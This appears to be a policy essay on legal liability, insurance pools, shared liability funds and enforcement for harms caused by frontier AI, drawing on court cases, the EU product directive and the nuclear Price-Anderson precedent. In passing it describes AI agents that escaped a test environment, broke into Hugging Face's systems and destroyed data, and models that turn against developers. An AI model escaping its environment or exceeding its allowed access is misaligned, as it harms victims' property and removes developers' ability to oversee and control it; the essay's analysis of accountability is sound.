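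Some evidence from other industries suggests that companies respond to liability. In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), Pat Akey and Ian Appel studied a 1998 Supreme Court decision that gave parent companies more protection from the cost of cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. They estimated that the subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 per cent as a result. Emissions are routine and measurable, though, so the finding is better evidence about frequent, modest harms than about a catastrophe that has never happened.

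### When regulation works better

The economist Steven Shavell compared liability with safety regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He gave four conditions that determine which works better:

- **Knowledge.** Liability works better when companies know more than regulators about the dangers and the possible precautions, because it leaves the choice of precautions to them.
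- **Ability to pay.** Regulation works better when the harm could exceed what the company owns.
- **Chance of a lawsuit.** Regulation works better when companies often escape suit, for example because victims cannot trace the harm or each lost too little to go to court.
- **Administrative cost.** Liability is cheaper when accidents are rare, because courts act only after harm while a regulator has to supervise everyone all the time.

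If an agent deletes a customer's files, liability is mostly better suited than regulation, because the developer knows its product, can pay the damages and is easy to identify. In a catastrophe, the developer may still know more than any regulator, but it could not pay the damages. Liability also costs less to administer, but that matters little when there are only a few frontier developers to supervise. Shavell thought it was often best to use both liability and regulation.

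Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung give a similar ranking in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024). They would probably choose regulation if they could have only one, but they see tort law as a way to fill the gap until regulation exists and as a useful addition afterwards. Juries in many states are harder to lobby than a single agency. Liability can also reward a developer for being safer than regulations require, since courts usually treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient for reasonable care.

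### Three claims a victim could bring

Suppose a developer's AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers and destroys its records. The hospital could try three kinds of claim in a US court. State laws differ, so the table gives only the general pattern.

| Claim | What the hospital must prove | Where the claim may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer failed to take reasonable care, and this caused damage that it could have foreseen | The hospital cannot name a precaution that would have prevented the attack, or cannot trace the attack to the developer |
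| Product liability | The agent is a product, it was defective, and the defect caused the damage | The court regards software as a service, or the developer had not yet released the agent |
| Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity | The developer's activity was highly dangerous even with reasonable care, and that danger caused the damage | The court refuses to add AI to the short list of such activities |

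Experts disagree about how hard negligence would be to prove. Weil expects it to be extremely difficult, because the victim has to identify a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury. Van der Merwe and colleagues are more hopeful. In their example, researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, which then escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. They think existing law could plausibly make the company pay. The difficulty would depend on the kind of failure. A victim of an accident like the July break-in could point to alerts that staff dismissed and a network that was not properly closed. If a model turned against its developer in a way that no known training method could have prevented, the victim would have much less evidence of negligence.

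A claim can also fail because the harm is hard to trace to the developer. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Even if she does, the developer can argue that the criminal's act was a separate cause of the harm that it could not have foreseen. AI companies' own public warnings about misuse weaken this argument, but some courts have protected gun makers from suits even when the misuse was entirely foreseeable.

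Negligence law also does not cover many financial losses. After a gas leak near Los Angeles, California's Supreme Court held in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) that local businesses could not recover lost income when they had suffered no injury or property damage. If an AI-driven attack stopped a payment network for a week, much of the loss would also be purely financial, and even a developer that could afford to pay might owe nothing for it.

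Product liability depends first on whether an AI system is a product. US courts have usually declined to treat standalone software as one, but the law is changing. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against the company behind the chatbot Character.AI, which a mother blamed for her son's suicide. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the question. Most tort claims settle, which is one reason the law develops slowly.

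Strict liability for dangerous activities already covers keeping wild animals and storing explosives in populated areas. To decide whether it applies, courts consider how large the risk is, whether care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is and whether it is common. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that advanced AI creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. Strict liability suits the July break-in, since only a few companies run large groups of agents trained to hack. It suits a released model less well, because courts rarely apply it to dangerous objects that have left their maker's control.

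### Tumbler Ridge and other private suits

The largest group of private suits against a frontier developer concerns a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people there, six of them at the town's secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier. According to complaints described in The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), an internal safety team recommended referring her chats to the police, and company leaders overruled it. OpenAI closed the account, but she opened another. The company says the chats did not meet its threshold for a referral, and Altman has apologised for not alerting the police.

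Families, survivors, the school district and the provincial government have filed 41 suits against OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in California. The province's complaint has eight counts, including negligence, and seeks compensatory and punitive damages, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Premier David Eby blamed OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation for the suits that witnesses filed in September, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

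On 18 November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss every suit. Its arguments bear on each of the main claims:

- **It had no duty to warn.** The husband of one victim relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, according to McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*.
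- **ChatGPT is not a product.** OpenAI calls it a "dynamic" online service, as Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports.
- **The chats are protected speech.** OpenAI says that conversations with a chatbot deserve the same First Amendment protection as books and video games.

The lack of a licence is a weak defence. Psychotherapists have a duty because they learn of a threat and can do something about it, and the plaintiffs say OpenAI was in that position. OpenAI's argument about the facts is stronger. It says that none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that her use fell from about 30 messages a day to about three starting in November 2025. If this is right, a jury could conclude that the company had reason to fear some violence but could not have foreseen this attack.

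If a ruling for the families rested only on what OpenAI's reviewers knew, a developer that never reviewed flagged chats would be safer from suits than one that did. Courts could avoid this by asking whether the company's monitoring was reasonable, which would also count against a company that chose not to look. A ruling for OpenAI on free speech grounds would matter less for rogue agents, because breaking into a computer isn't speech.

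The court has not yet decided whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty. The first plaintiffs sued in April, and on 17 December the judge is due to hear OpenAI's request to move the litigation to British Columbia. The company argues that the province's courts are best placed to judge matters such as local policing and mental health care (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The plaintiffs reply that most of the people who reviewed the account worked in California, and that British Columbia's wrongful death rules would leave some families with very little.

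The suits are already making evidence public. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that on 3 December the judge refused to keep most of the chat records secret. She let the parties redact only instructions for making weapons and one person's name, and gave the plaintiffs until 8 December to file versions of their complaints with nothing else removed. If the cases had settled before this stage, the families would have been paid, but the public would have learned much less.

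Private litigation over the Hugging Face break-in has hardly begun. In late September a California nonprofit sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition law, according to *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* in The Indian Express. Private plaintiffs under that law must have lost money or property, and they can win a court order or repayment but not damages. The case may therefore do little to settle what a developer owes to people harmed by its agents. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic has called liability for autonomous AI an open legal question.

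### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles that software is a product under EU liability law. It applies to products that companies first sell or put into service from 9 December 2026. A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anyone was careless.

The directive also helps victims who cannot examine how an AI system works. Once a victim presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions. It cannot use a contract to escape liability to the victim, or reduce what it owes by showing that a hacker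 contributed to the damage.

The directive leaves large gaps for frontier AI. Only individuals can claim, not companies or public bodies. It does not cover property used only for work, or data used for work. A developer has a defence if it never put the product on the market or into service, or if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Hugging Face could not have claimed under these rules for the July break-in, because it is a company, the stolen data were used for work, and the agents were still being tested. The scientific knowledge defence might also cover a new form of misalignment, which would protect the developer in the cases that most worry the UN panel.

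Member states are carrying out the directive at different speeds. Germany published its new act in October. The act lets courts demand evidence from suppliers and market regulators as well as the defendant, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Spain is still at an early stage. Italy has gone beyond product law. Its decree on harm from AI systems, in force since 30 September, includes a rebuttable presumption of causation, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*. In the UK, the Law Commission has proposed treating software and AI as products, but its final report is not due until late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

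The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022, which might have filled some of the gaps, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return on 22 October 2026, and that one Green member wants a new act to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. But the AI Act gives regulators powers over developers, and someone whose records an agent has destroyed needs compensation. The case for covering tests is strong because much of the summer's damage came from them.

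### Proposals to limit liability

Some legislators want to protect developers from lawsuits. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would shield a developer when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses its system to serve a client and the system makes a mistake. The developer would have to publish the system's design specifications and known limits, and would lose the protection if it had been reckless. This protection is reasonable for ordinary errors, since a doctor can check a diagnosis and usually carries insurance.

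An Illinois bill of 2026, SB 3444, went much further as introduced. It would shield frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, unless they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. In return, they would have to publish safety and transparency reports. A developer that was careless but not reckless could therefore avoid liability for the largest accidents and still be liable for smaller ones.

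A safe harbour shields a company from some liability if it meets stated conditions. If those conditions are demanding, it can improve safety by giving developers a reason to meet them. It also gives developers some certainty about what they owe. Publishing a report that the company writes itself is not a demanding condition. A better safe harbour would require a good result from an auditor the developer did not choose, and would protect the company only from punitive damages, so that victims would still receive compensation.

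### When the harm is larger than the company

The arguments over fault, product liability and safe harbours concern whether a developer owes damages, but after a catastrophe it may owe far more than it has. Suppose a precaution costs $3 billion and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. It reduces expected harm to society by $10 billion, so it is worth buying. But a firm worth $200 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss falls by only $2 billion. A self-interested board would decline to spend $3 billion to save $2 billion.

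After the harm, a court would easily find the firm negligent, because the precaution costs less than the harm it would have prevented. Strict liability would make the victims' case easier to prove but would not change the firm's calculation.

A firm worth more than $300 billion would buy the precaution, since 1 per cent of its value would exceed the cost. With a larger possible catastrophe, the firm would again have too little incentive to prevent it. If the possible harm were $10 trillion, the same one-point reduction in risk would be worth $100 billion to society, but a firm worth $300 billion would spend no more than $3 billion on it.

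Companies can also deliberately limit the assets they could lose in a lawsuit. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found that small companies multiplied in hazardous US industries as liability for workers' long-term illnesses grew, apparently because large firms were moving dangerous work out to them. A frontier developer could similarly put its riskiest training runs in a subsidiary with few assets, so a liability law for AI would need to make the parent company pay as well.

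### Charging for a catastrophe in advance

Weil proposes making firms pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens, because afterwards there may be no firm left to pay or court to order payment. If an AI system caused a smaller harm that shares its causes with a possible catastrophe, the court would award punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish or deter. These damages would cover the part of the catastrophic risk that no court could make the firm pay for after a catastrophe.

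In the example, the firm could pay $200 billion of the $1 trillion, which leaves $800 billion that nobody could collect. At a 2 per cent chance, that is $16 billion of expected harm. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the same weakness first causes a smaller, compensable case. The punitive damages in that case should then be

D = U ÷ q = $16 billion ÷ 0.4 = $40 billion,

where U is the uncollectable expected harm and q is the chance of the smaller case.

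If the precaution halves both chances, the firm now has a reason to buy it. Its expected punitive damages fall from $16 billion to $8 billion, and its expected loss in the catastrophe falls from $4 billion to $2 billion. By spending $3 billion, the firm saves $10 billion in total, the same amount society saves.

The result depends on the precaution reducing both risks. Suppose the firm could instead spend $1 billion to cut the chance of the smaller case to 4 per cent, without changing the chance of the catastrophe. It might block the network route its agents used to escape, but leave in place the training that makes them try to escape. The table leaves out ordinary compensation in the smaller case and assumes the court keeps the damages at $40 billion.

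| What the firm does | Chance of smaller case | Chance of catastrophe | Damages it expects to pay | Cost of the measures | Total cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 2% | $20 billion | $0 | $20 billion |
| Buys the precaution that halves both risks | 20% | 1% | $10 billion | $3 billion | $13 billion |
| Prevents only smaller cases | 4% | 2% | $5.6 billion | $1 billion | $6.6 billion |
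| Does both | 2% | 1% | $2.8 billion | $4 billion | $6.8 billion |

The firm does best by preventing only the smaller cases, which saves it more than $13 billion but leaves the catastrophe as likely as before. It then has no reason to add the better precaution, which would cost $3 billion and save it only $2.8 billion. Preventing the smaller cases also removes near misses that might have warned society.

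Weil acknowledges this problem in a discussion below his post. He would award punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective way of preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. The firm could not then escape punitive damages cheaply by blocking one network route, because a harm it could prevent that way would carry none. The rule is sound in principle, but a court would have to know which fixes deal with the underlying danger. Researchers disagree about that, and the firm has the best evidence.

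He also accepts that the scheme works poorly if developers expect few warnings, because the damages have to be larger when a smaller case is less likely. If the chance of a smaller case were 8 per cent, the damages would be $200 billion, which is everything the firm owns. At any lower chance, the firm could not pay them in full. The damages depend just as much on the estimated chance of a catastrophe. A jury that put it at 0.2 per cent instead of 2 per cent would award $4 billion instead of $40 billion.

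Existing law is a further obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened, so he expects the change to come from legislatures. The US Constitution also limits the size of punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be acceptable. A $40 billion award would then need more than $4 billion in compensation, and a near miss causes far less harm than that. A legislature might avoid the limit by charging developers a fee for dangerous incidents, paid into a public fund, which would also avoid giving one plaintiff a $40 billion windfall.

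### Whether the law needs to change

The idea that developers should pay for harm their agents cause has gained some unusual supporters. The Indian Express lists Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, the White House adviser David Sacks and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. Stanciuc reports that Altman has floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. These supporters may agree less than they seem to, since Khan was referring to existing laws, and someone can support liability for carelessness but oppose it for accidents that care could not have prevented.

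The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026) calls for strict liability for those who develop and release the most powerful systems, if the systems cause catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. This would probably help most with harms between $1 billion and the value of the company, where the developer can pay and proving fault is the main obstacle. But Tsalidis also says that a single failure could be too large for any insurer to absorb. Strict liability adds little deterrence against a failure of that size.

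Others put more weight on existing law. In a RAND report, *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey argue that developers already have a duty of reasonable care and are more exposed to liability if they fall behind the industry's best safety practices. Ramakrishnan, van der Merwe and Anderljung make much the same case in their article, but would like legislation to adapt tort law to AI. Neither work treats liability as sufficient for catastrophes. Both suggest that a developer should not wait for an AI statute before taking precautions, and the Tumbler Ridge suits support this.

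Liability is needed even though developers already fear losing their companies and their lives in a catastrophe. Some sceptics say this fear is enough, but it is much too weak. An executive who valued her own life at $1 billion would value a one-percentage-point reduction in the risk at $10 million, when it is worth $10 billion to society. The fear also doesn't restrain an executive who thinks the danger is negligible. Liability has the same weakness, because damages deter a firm only to the extent that it expects to pay them. Weil would therefore also require developers to carry insurance, so that a more cautious company would have to agree to cover the risk.

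Strict liability could also have drawbacks that its supporters overlook. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that it might curtail open-source AI and push developers into their customers' businesses. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot monitor or recall the copies, so it would be liable for uses it could not stop. One that sells access to other companies might prefer to offer the final service itself if it has to pay for their mistakes. Curtailing open-source releases may be desirable for models that could help cause a catastrophe, but it would be a loss for other models. Applying strict liability only above a threshold of dangerous capabilities would limit that loss.

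The objection that courts act too late is harder to answer. A tort case can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, while frontier developers replace their models within months. Judges also cannot announce a rule before a suitable case reaches them. Weil concedes that if AI advances very quickly, early cases will not finish in time to change what developers expect. A legislature, however, can specify before any accident which harms carry strict liability and whether that includes harm from internal tests. Developers could then factor in the cost when planning their next training run.

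## Making sure the money is there: insurance and shared funds

A clear rule about what a developer owes does little for victims if the developer cannot pay. Weil proposes compulsory insurance. Another proposal would make developers pay one another's unpaid damages. Both would probably get more money to victims, but they are less certain to reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

### How an insurer can act as a regulator

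An insurer that has to pay for a developer's accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can charge risky clients more, inspect them, and refuse to cover a company that lacks particular safeguards. It also sees the losses of many clients, so it may notice a pattern that one company would miss.

An insurance premium has an advantage over the threat of a lawsuit because the developer pays it every year, even if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a developer pays $200 million a year for $2 billion of cover, and the insurer offers a 25 per cent discount for better isolation of its AI agents. If the isolation costs $30 million a year, the developer saves $20 million a year by installing it, even if its executives think a catastrophe is far-fetched.

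Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else will pay for its mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers limit it by making clients pay the first part of any loss and by refusing claims that arise from gross negligence. But insurers can also reduce their own losses without reducing harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites research which found that cyber insurers hired lawyers who buried damaging information about their clients' security, which makes a client harder to sue without making it safer.

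The evidence from pollution insurance is mixed, and the pattern matters for AI. In the studies Trout reviews, insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes made companies less careful, while insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks tended to reduce harm.

### When it should work for frontier AI

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures AI risks, though it did not fund his research. He asks whether uninsured companies take too little care, and then whether insurers could correct this. The table lists his main conditions and his verdict on each.

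| Condition | Why it matters | Verdict for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Companies take too little care | Otherwise insurers have nothing to correct | Met for catastrophes that harm outsiders, because of the race between developers and overconfident founders. Much weaker for small accidents and harm to customers |
| Companies could not pay for the harm | Premiums charge them for losses they would otherwise escape | At a loss of $20 billion, not met for the technology giants but plausible for start-ups |
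| Clients are few and large | Inspecting each one is worth the cost | Met |
| Insurers can price the risk | Safer clients can then pay less | Difficult, because the technology is new and changes quickly |
| Liability is clear and strict | Preventing harm then pays better than legal manoeuvring | Needs a change in the law |
| The insurer is a specialist, ideally owned by its clients | It knows the industry and shares its clients' interest in safety | Unlikely without government intervention |
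| Insurers face little competition | Rivals cannot profit from safety research that one insurer paid for | Likely if the law requires very large cover |

Trout concludes that insurance could make frontier AI considerably safer, but that the market will not do this by itself. In his view, developers' ability to pay depends on the size of the loss. He thinks no company can buy more than $20 billion of cover, and a $1 trillion catastrophe would bankrupt most developers.

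Insurers have priced recognised risks better than one might expect, but have done poorly with risks they had not recognised. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, US insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport then rose more than 275-fold. Trout would therefore require AI insurers to search systematically for new threats. He adds that even crude pricing, based on the scale of a developer's operations, would discourage developers from expanding too fast.

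### What developers can buy now

The insurance on sale for AI risks would cover only a tiny share of the losses from a catastrophe. The reinsurer Munich Re insures against errors by AI models for up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that such cover "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

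In the filing it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic likewise warned prospective investors that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Insurance also did not fully cover a smaller loss, Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

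Insurers are removing AI risks from ordinary policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for US insurers, published an optional exclusion for injury and property damage arising from generative AI. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* also describes an "absolute" exclusion from the insurer Berkley, for any claim arising from anyone's actual or alleged use of AI. By the middle of the year, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Insurers can file an exclusion without using it, so this figure does not measure how many customers have lost cover.

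Most existing policies are "silent", meaning they neither include nor exclude AI. The broker Aon puts more than 90 per cent of insured AI risk in this category. Courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favour, so silence can help a developer after an ordinary accident. It is unlikely to help after a catastrophe, because Trout expects existing policies to exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Policies written specifically for AI also have gaps. Some exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, which could rule out any frontier model.

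Insurers could also discourage the internal reporting that safety depends on. The White House adviser David Sacks has suggested that insurers could sometimes deny cover to a company's directors because someone inside the company reported a safety problem. This would give directors a reason to fix problems, but a stronger reason to keep people from writing them down. It would be better to deny cover to directors who ignore such reports.

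Trout would create the missing market by law. Only the few frontier developers would have to buy insurance, for perhaps $2 billion or more each, and only against specified catastrophes. A developer could not use an insurer it owns, because that insurer would do little to challenge its parent. Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse policies much above $500 million, so the developers would have to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they didn't, the government would force insurers to offer cover through a joint pool.

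### The nuclear precedent

In the United States, electricity companies were largely unwilling to build nuclear reactors without affordable insurance, which insurers would not offer on their own. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to settle who would pay for an accident. Participants in the Washington panel that Keith reported on discussed using the act as a model for AI.

The money comes in two layers:

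- **Insurance.** Since 2024, the operator of each large nuclear plant has had to carry $500 million of liability insurance. A pool of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, provides it.
- **Later payments.** If an accident costs more, every operator owes up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, whoever caused the accident. It pays no more than about $25 million per reactor in any year.

With roughly 95 reactors and a possible 5 per cent surcharge, the two layers come to about $16 billion, which is the limit of the operators' liability. Congress has promised to consider further compensation if an accident costs more, but not to pay any particular amount. In return for the cap, operators give up most of their legal defences after a serious accident, so victims do not have to prove carelessness.

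The largest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and no accident has required the second layer. A worse accident could easily exhaust both layers. In 2016 Japan's government estimated compensation for the Fukushima disaster at 7.9 trillion yen, then about $70 billion.

### Whether it bought safety or gave a subsidy

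Supporters can point to American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it considers riskier. Its ratings correlate with the public regulator's reports. Trout also describes a 1981 study that inferred from insurers' premiums that they expected serious core damage about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. A government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years, but a later analysis of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

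This is good evidence that insurers can measure a rare risk, but weaker evidence that they reduce it. American Nuclear Insurers and its forerunners had covered the nuclear industry for two decades before Three Mile Island. Since 1975 operators had also owed payments for one another's accidents, yet they created no effective body to police themselves until after the meltdown. They then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and ranks plants, and a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Trout recounts that the institute once got an operator's two most senior executives removed by passing damaging information to the public regulator. Even the industry's most successful private regulation therefore depended partly on a government body with the power to act.

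The mutual also insures mainly operators' own property and lost income. Operators have a strong reason to support inspections because they could lose a reactor worth billions. AI developers may lack that reason when the property their agents could damage, such as a hospital, belongs to someone else.

The cap is a subsidy because operators do not pay to insure the harm above it. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell (1990) estimated that the subsidy was worth about $22 million per reactor per year after Congress raised the cap in 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes (1998) corrected their method and got about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office (2008) estimated $600,000. These estimates depend heavily on how likely a very large accident is thought to be, and experts disagree about that far more for AI than for nuclear power.

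The act may have both made plants safer and subsidised them. The subsidy is a greater worry for AI than for nuclear plants, because catastrophic harm from AI could exceed any affordable cap by a much wider margin.

### Making rivals share the bill

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a version of the second layer for AI. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. US states already use a similar arrangement to protect customers of insurers that fail.

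Suppose one developer causes $100 billion of harm. It can pay $30 billion before going bankrupt, and its insurer pays $1 billion. The table shows what happens if five other developers split the remaining $69 billion equally.

| Who bears the loss | Without sharing | With sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer at fault | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| Its insurer | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Five other developers | Nothing | $13.8 billion each |
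| Victims | $69 billion | Nothing |

The five rivals would then have a reason to watch the sixth. If each puts the chance of this accident at 1 per cent, each one's expected cost is $138 million. An inspection programme that halved the chance would save each of them $69 million, or $345 million together. No rival would pay $100 million for the programme alone, but all five would gain by paying $20 million each. Friedman expects such incentives to produce safety agreements, shared research and perhaps a mutual insurer like those some large US law firms have formed.

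Trout objects that nuclear operators owed similar payments from 1975 and did little until Three Mile Island. This is a serious objection, but it isn't decisive, because each operator then owed only about $5 million per reactor. A board would find a possible bill of $13.8 billion much harder to ignore, unless its members thought such an accident was impossible.

Friedman would base each developer's share of the bill on its risk, estimated from figures such as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. If one of the five accounted for half the group's risk, it would pay $34.5 billion and the others about $8.6 billion each. This gives developers some reason to reduce their risk, but those figures mostly measure size. A large, careful company could owe more than a small, reckless one, so the formula should also include the results of independent audits.

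Sharing also creates moral hazard, since a developer might take more risks if its rivals will help pay. Friedman's simplest remedy is to make rivals pay only after the developer at fault has spent all its own money. He would consider exceptions, for example if the failing company were close to a safety breakthrough. But almost any developer could claim to be close to one, so exceptions would weaken the deterrent.

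The most obvious objection is that innocent companies pay, which would be indefensible as punishment but is easier to defend as compensation. Every frontier developer profits from an activity that puts outsiders at risk, and the victims are at least as innocent as the rivals. Developers would also know the rule in advance. But it would be unfair to make a company pay for a risk it could not inspect or influence, so the law should give the group the right to examine each member's safeguards.

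Payments this large could also cause one developer's failure to lead to another's. If one of the five could not pay its $13.8 billion share, the other four would each owe $17.25 billion. Capping each developer's share and spreading payments over several years, as the nuclear system does, would reduce this danger, but victims would wait longer or receive less.

Competition law is another difficulty. Friedman thinks genuine cooperation on safety would probably be legal, but he would add an explicit exemption to remove doubt. An exemption for sharing information about dangerous behaviour is easy to justify. Exempting an agreement to delay a model is harder to justify, because the delay could prevent a disaster or only protect the members' profits. Such agreements should require a public regulator's approval, and members should not be able to keep a new competitor out of the mutual.

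Sharing would also give the whole industry an interest in defeating the victims' lawsuit. A rival might otherwise have testified that the developer ignored ordinary precautions, but with sharing it would lose billions by doing so. Strict liability would help, because the case would depend less on such testimony.

The US government could not easily collect from a developer with no assets in the country. It could require foreign developers to deposit money before selling in the US, but it has less leverage over one that publishes its model's weights. If the shared fund covered a catastrophe caused by such a developer, US developers would be paying for a risk they could neither inspect nor prevent. It would be fairer to limit the fund to accidents its members cause and leave the rest to governments.

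### What no fund can cover

Private money would cover only a fraction of the losses in the worst cases. Trout puts the capital available to all US property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, and they need it for hurricanes and every other claim. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. An AI-assisted pandemic on that scale would cost more than fourteen times the insurers' entire capital. Payment also cannot undo deaths or a loss of human control over AI.

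A government could still charge developers in advance for the risk that insurers cannot cover. Trout suggests premiums based on risk, which would work like a tax and could pay for safety research. The government would have to estimate the risk, but even a charge based on a rough estimate would make dangerous development more expensive.

### Whether compulsory cover is a private licence

If the law requires AI developers to carry insurance, an insurer can stop a developer's work by refusing to sell it a policy. Compulsory cover had a similar effect in Texas, where a rule made oil and gas producers buy bonds guaranteeing that they would meet their environmental duties. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), Judson Boomhower found that about 6 per cent of producers left the market immediately, mostly small ones with worse environmental records, and that pollution then fell sharply.

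For catastrophic risk, an insurer's power to refuse cover is an advantage because it takes effect before the harm. But insurers are unelected. A stock insurer answers to its shareholders, and a mutual would answer to the applicant's competitors, which might turn the applicant away to protect their market. A rejected developer should therefore get written reasons and an appeal to a public regulator, which could order the joint pool to cover it.

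The opposite mistake could be more dangerous. An insurer with a $2 billion limit loses the same amount whether an accident causes $2 billion of harm or $2 trillion, so it has no financial reason to pay for safeguards that only reduce harm above that limit. Trout thinks a high limit would mostly solve this problem, because safety efforts probably change little once the potential damage passes a certain level. That may be true of a reactor, where the same precautions prevent small and large releases. It is less convincing for AI, where the cheapest fix may prevent only the smaller accidents, as with Weil's punitive damages.

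Nuclear operators need both a government licence and insurance, and frontier AI developers should too. An insurer should be able to refuse cover, but not to decide on the public's behalf that a model is safe enough.

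## Enforcing the rules: fines, court orders and blocked releases

A government that wants the final say on whether a model is safe enough needs a way to respond when a developer disobeys. It can fine the company, ask a court to change how the company operates, or block the model. In the second half of 2026, US states began trying all three on OpenAI.

### Certainty and severity

The earlier test for deterrence, p × S > G, treats the chance of a penalty and its size as interchangeable. A 10 per cent chance of a $1 billion fine and a 50 per cent chance of a $200 million fine both cost the developer $100 million on average.

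In practice, people seem to be deterred more by the likelihood of getting caught than by the harshness of the punishment. Daniel Nagin reached this conclusion in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review of research on crime. Most of that research is about individuals and ordinary crime, so it may not apply fully to companies. Tax evasion is a closer comparison. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Henrik Kleven and colleagues studied more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers and found substantial evasion on income that people reported themselves, but almost none on income that employers and banks also reported to the tax office.

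There are reasons to expect the same of AI companies. An executive may leave before the company receives a large fine, and an optimistic one will assume that nobody will find out. A company also cannot pay more than it owns, however large the fine. A regulator that heard about incidents from cloud providers and victims, as well as from developers, would have much the same advantage as the Danish tax office.

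### What inspections achieve

Inspections directly raise the chance of detecting violations, but their effect on injuries is usually hard to measure because inspectors tend to visit workplaces that have just had an accident, where injuries would probably have fallen anyway. California's workplace safety agency avoided this problem by randomly choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect.

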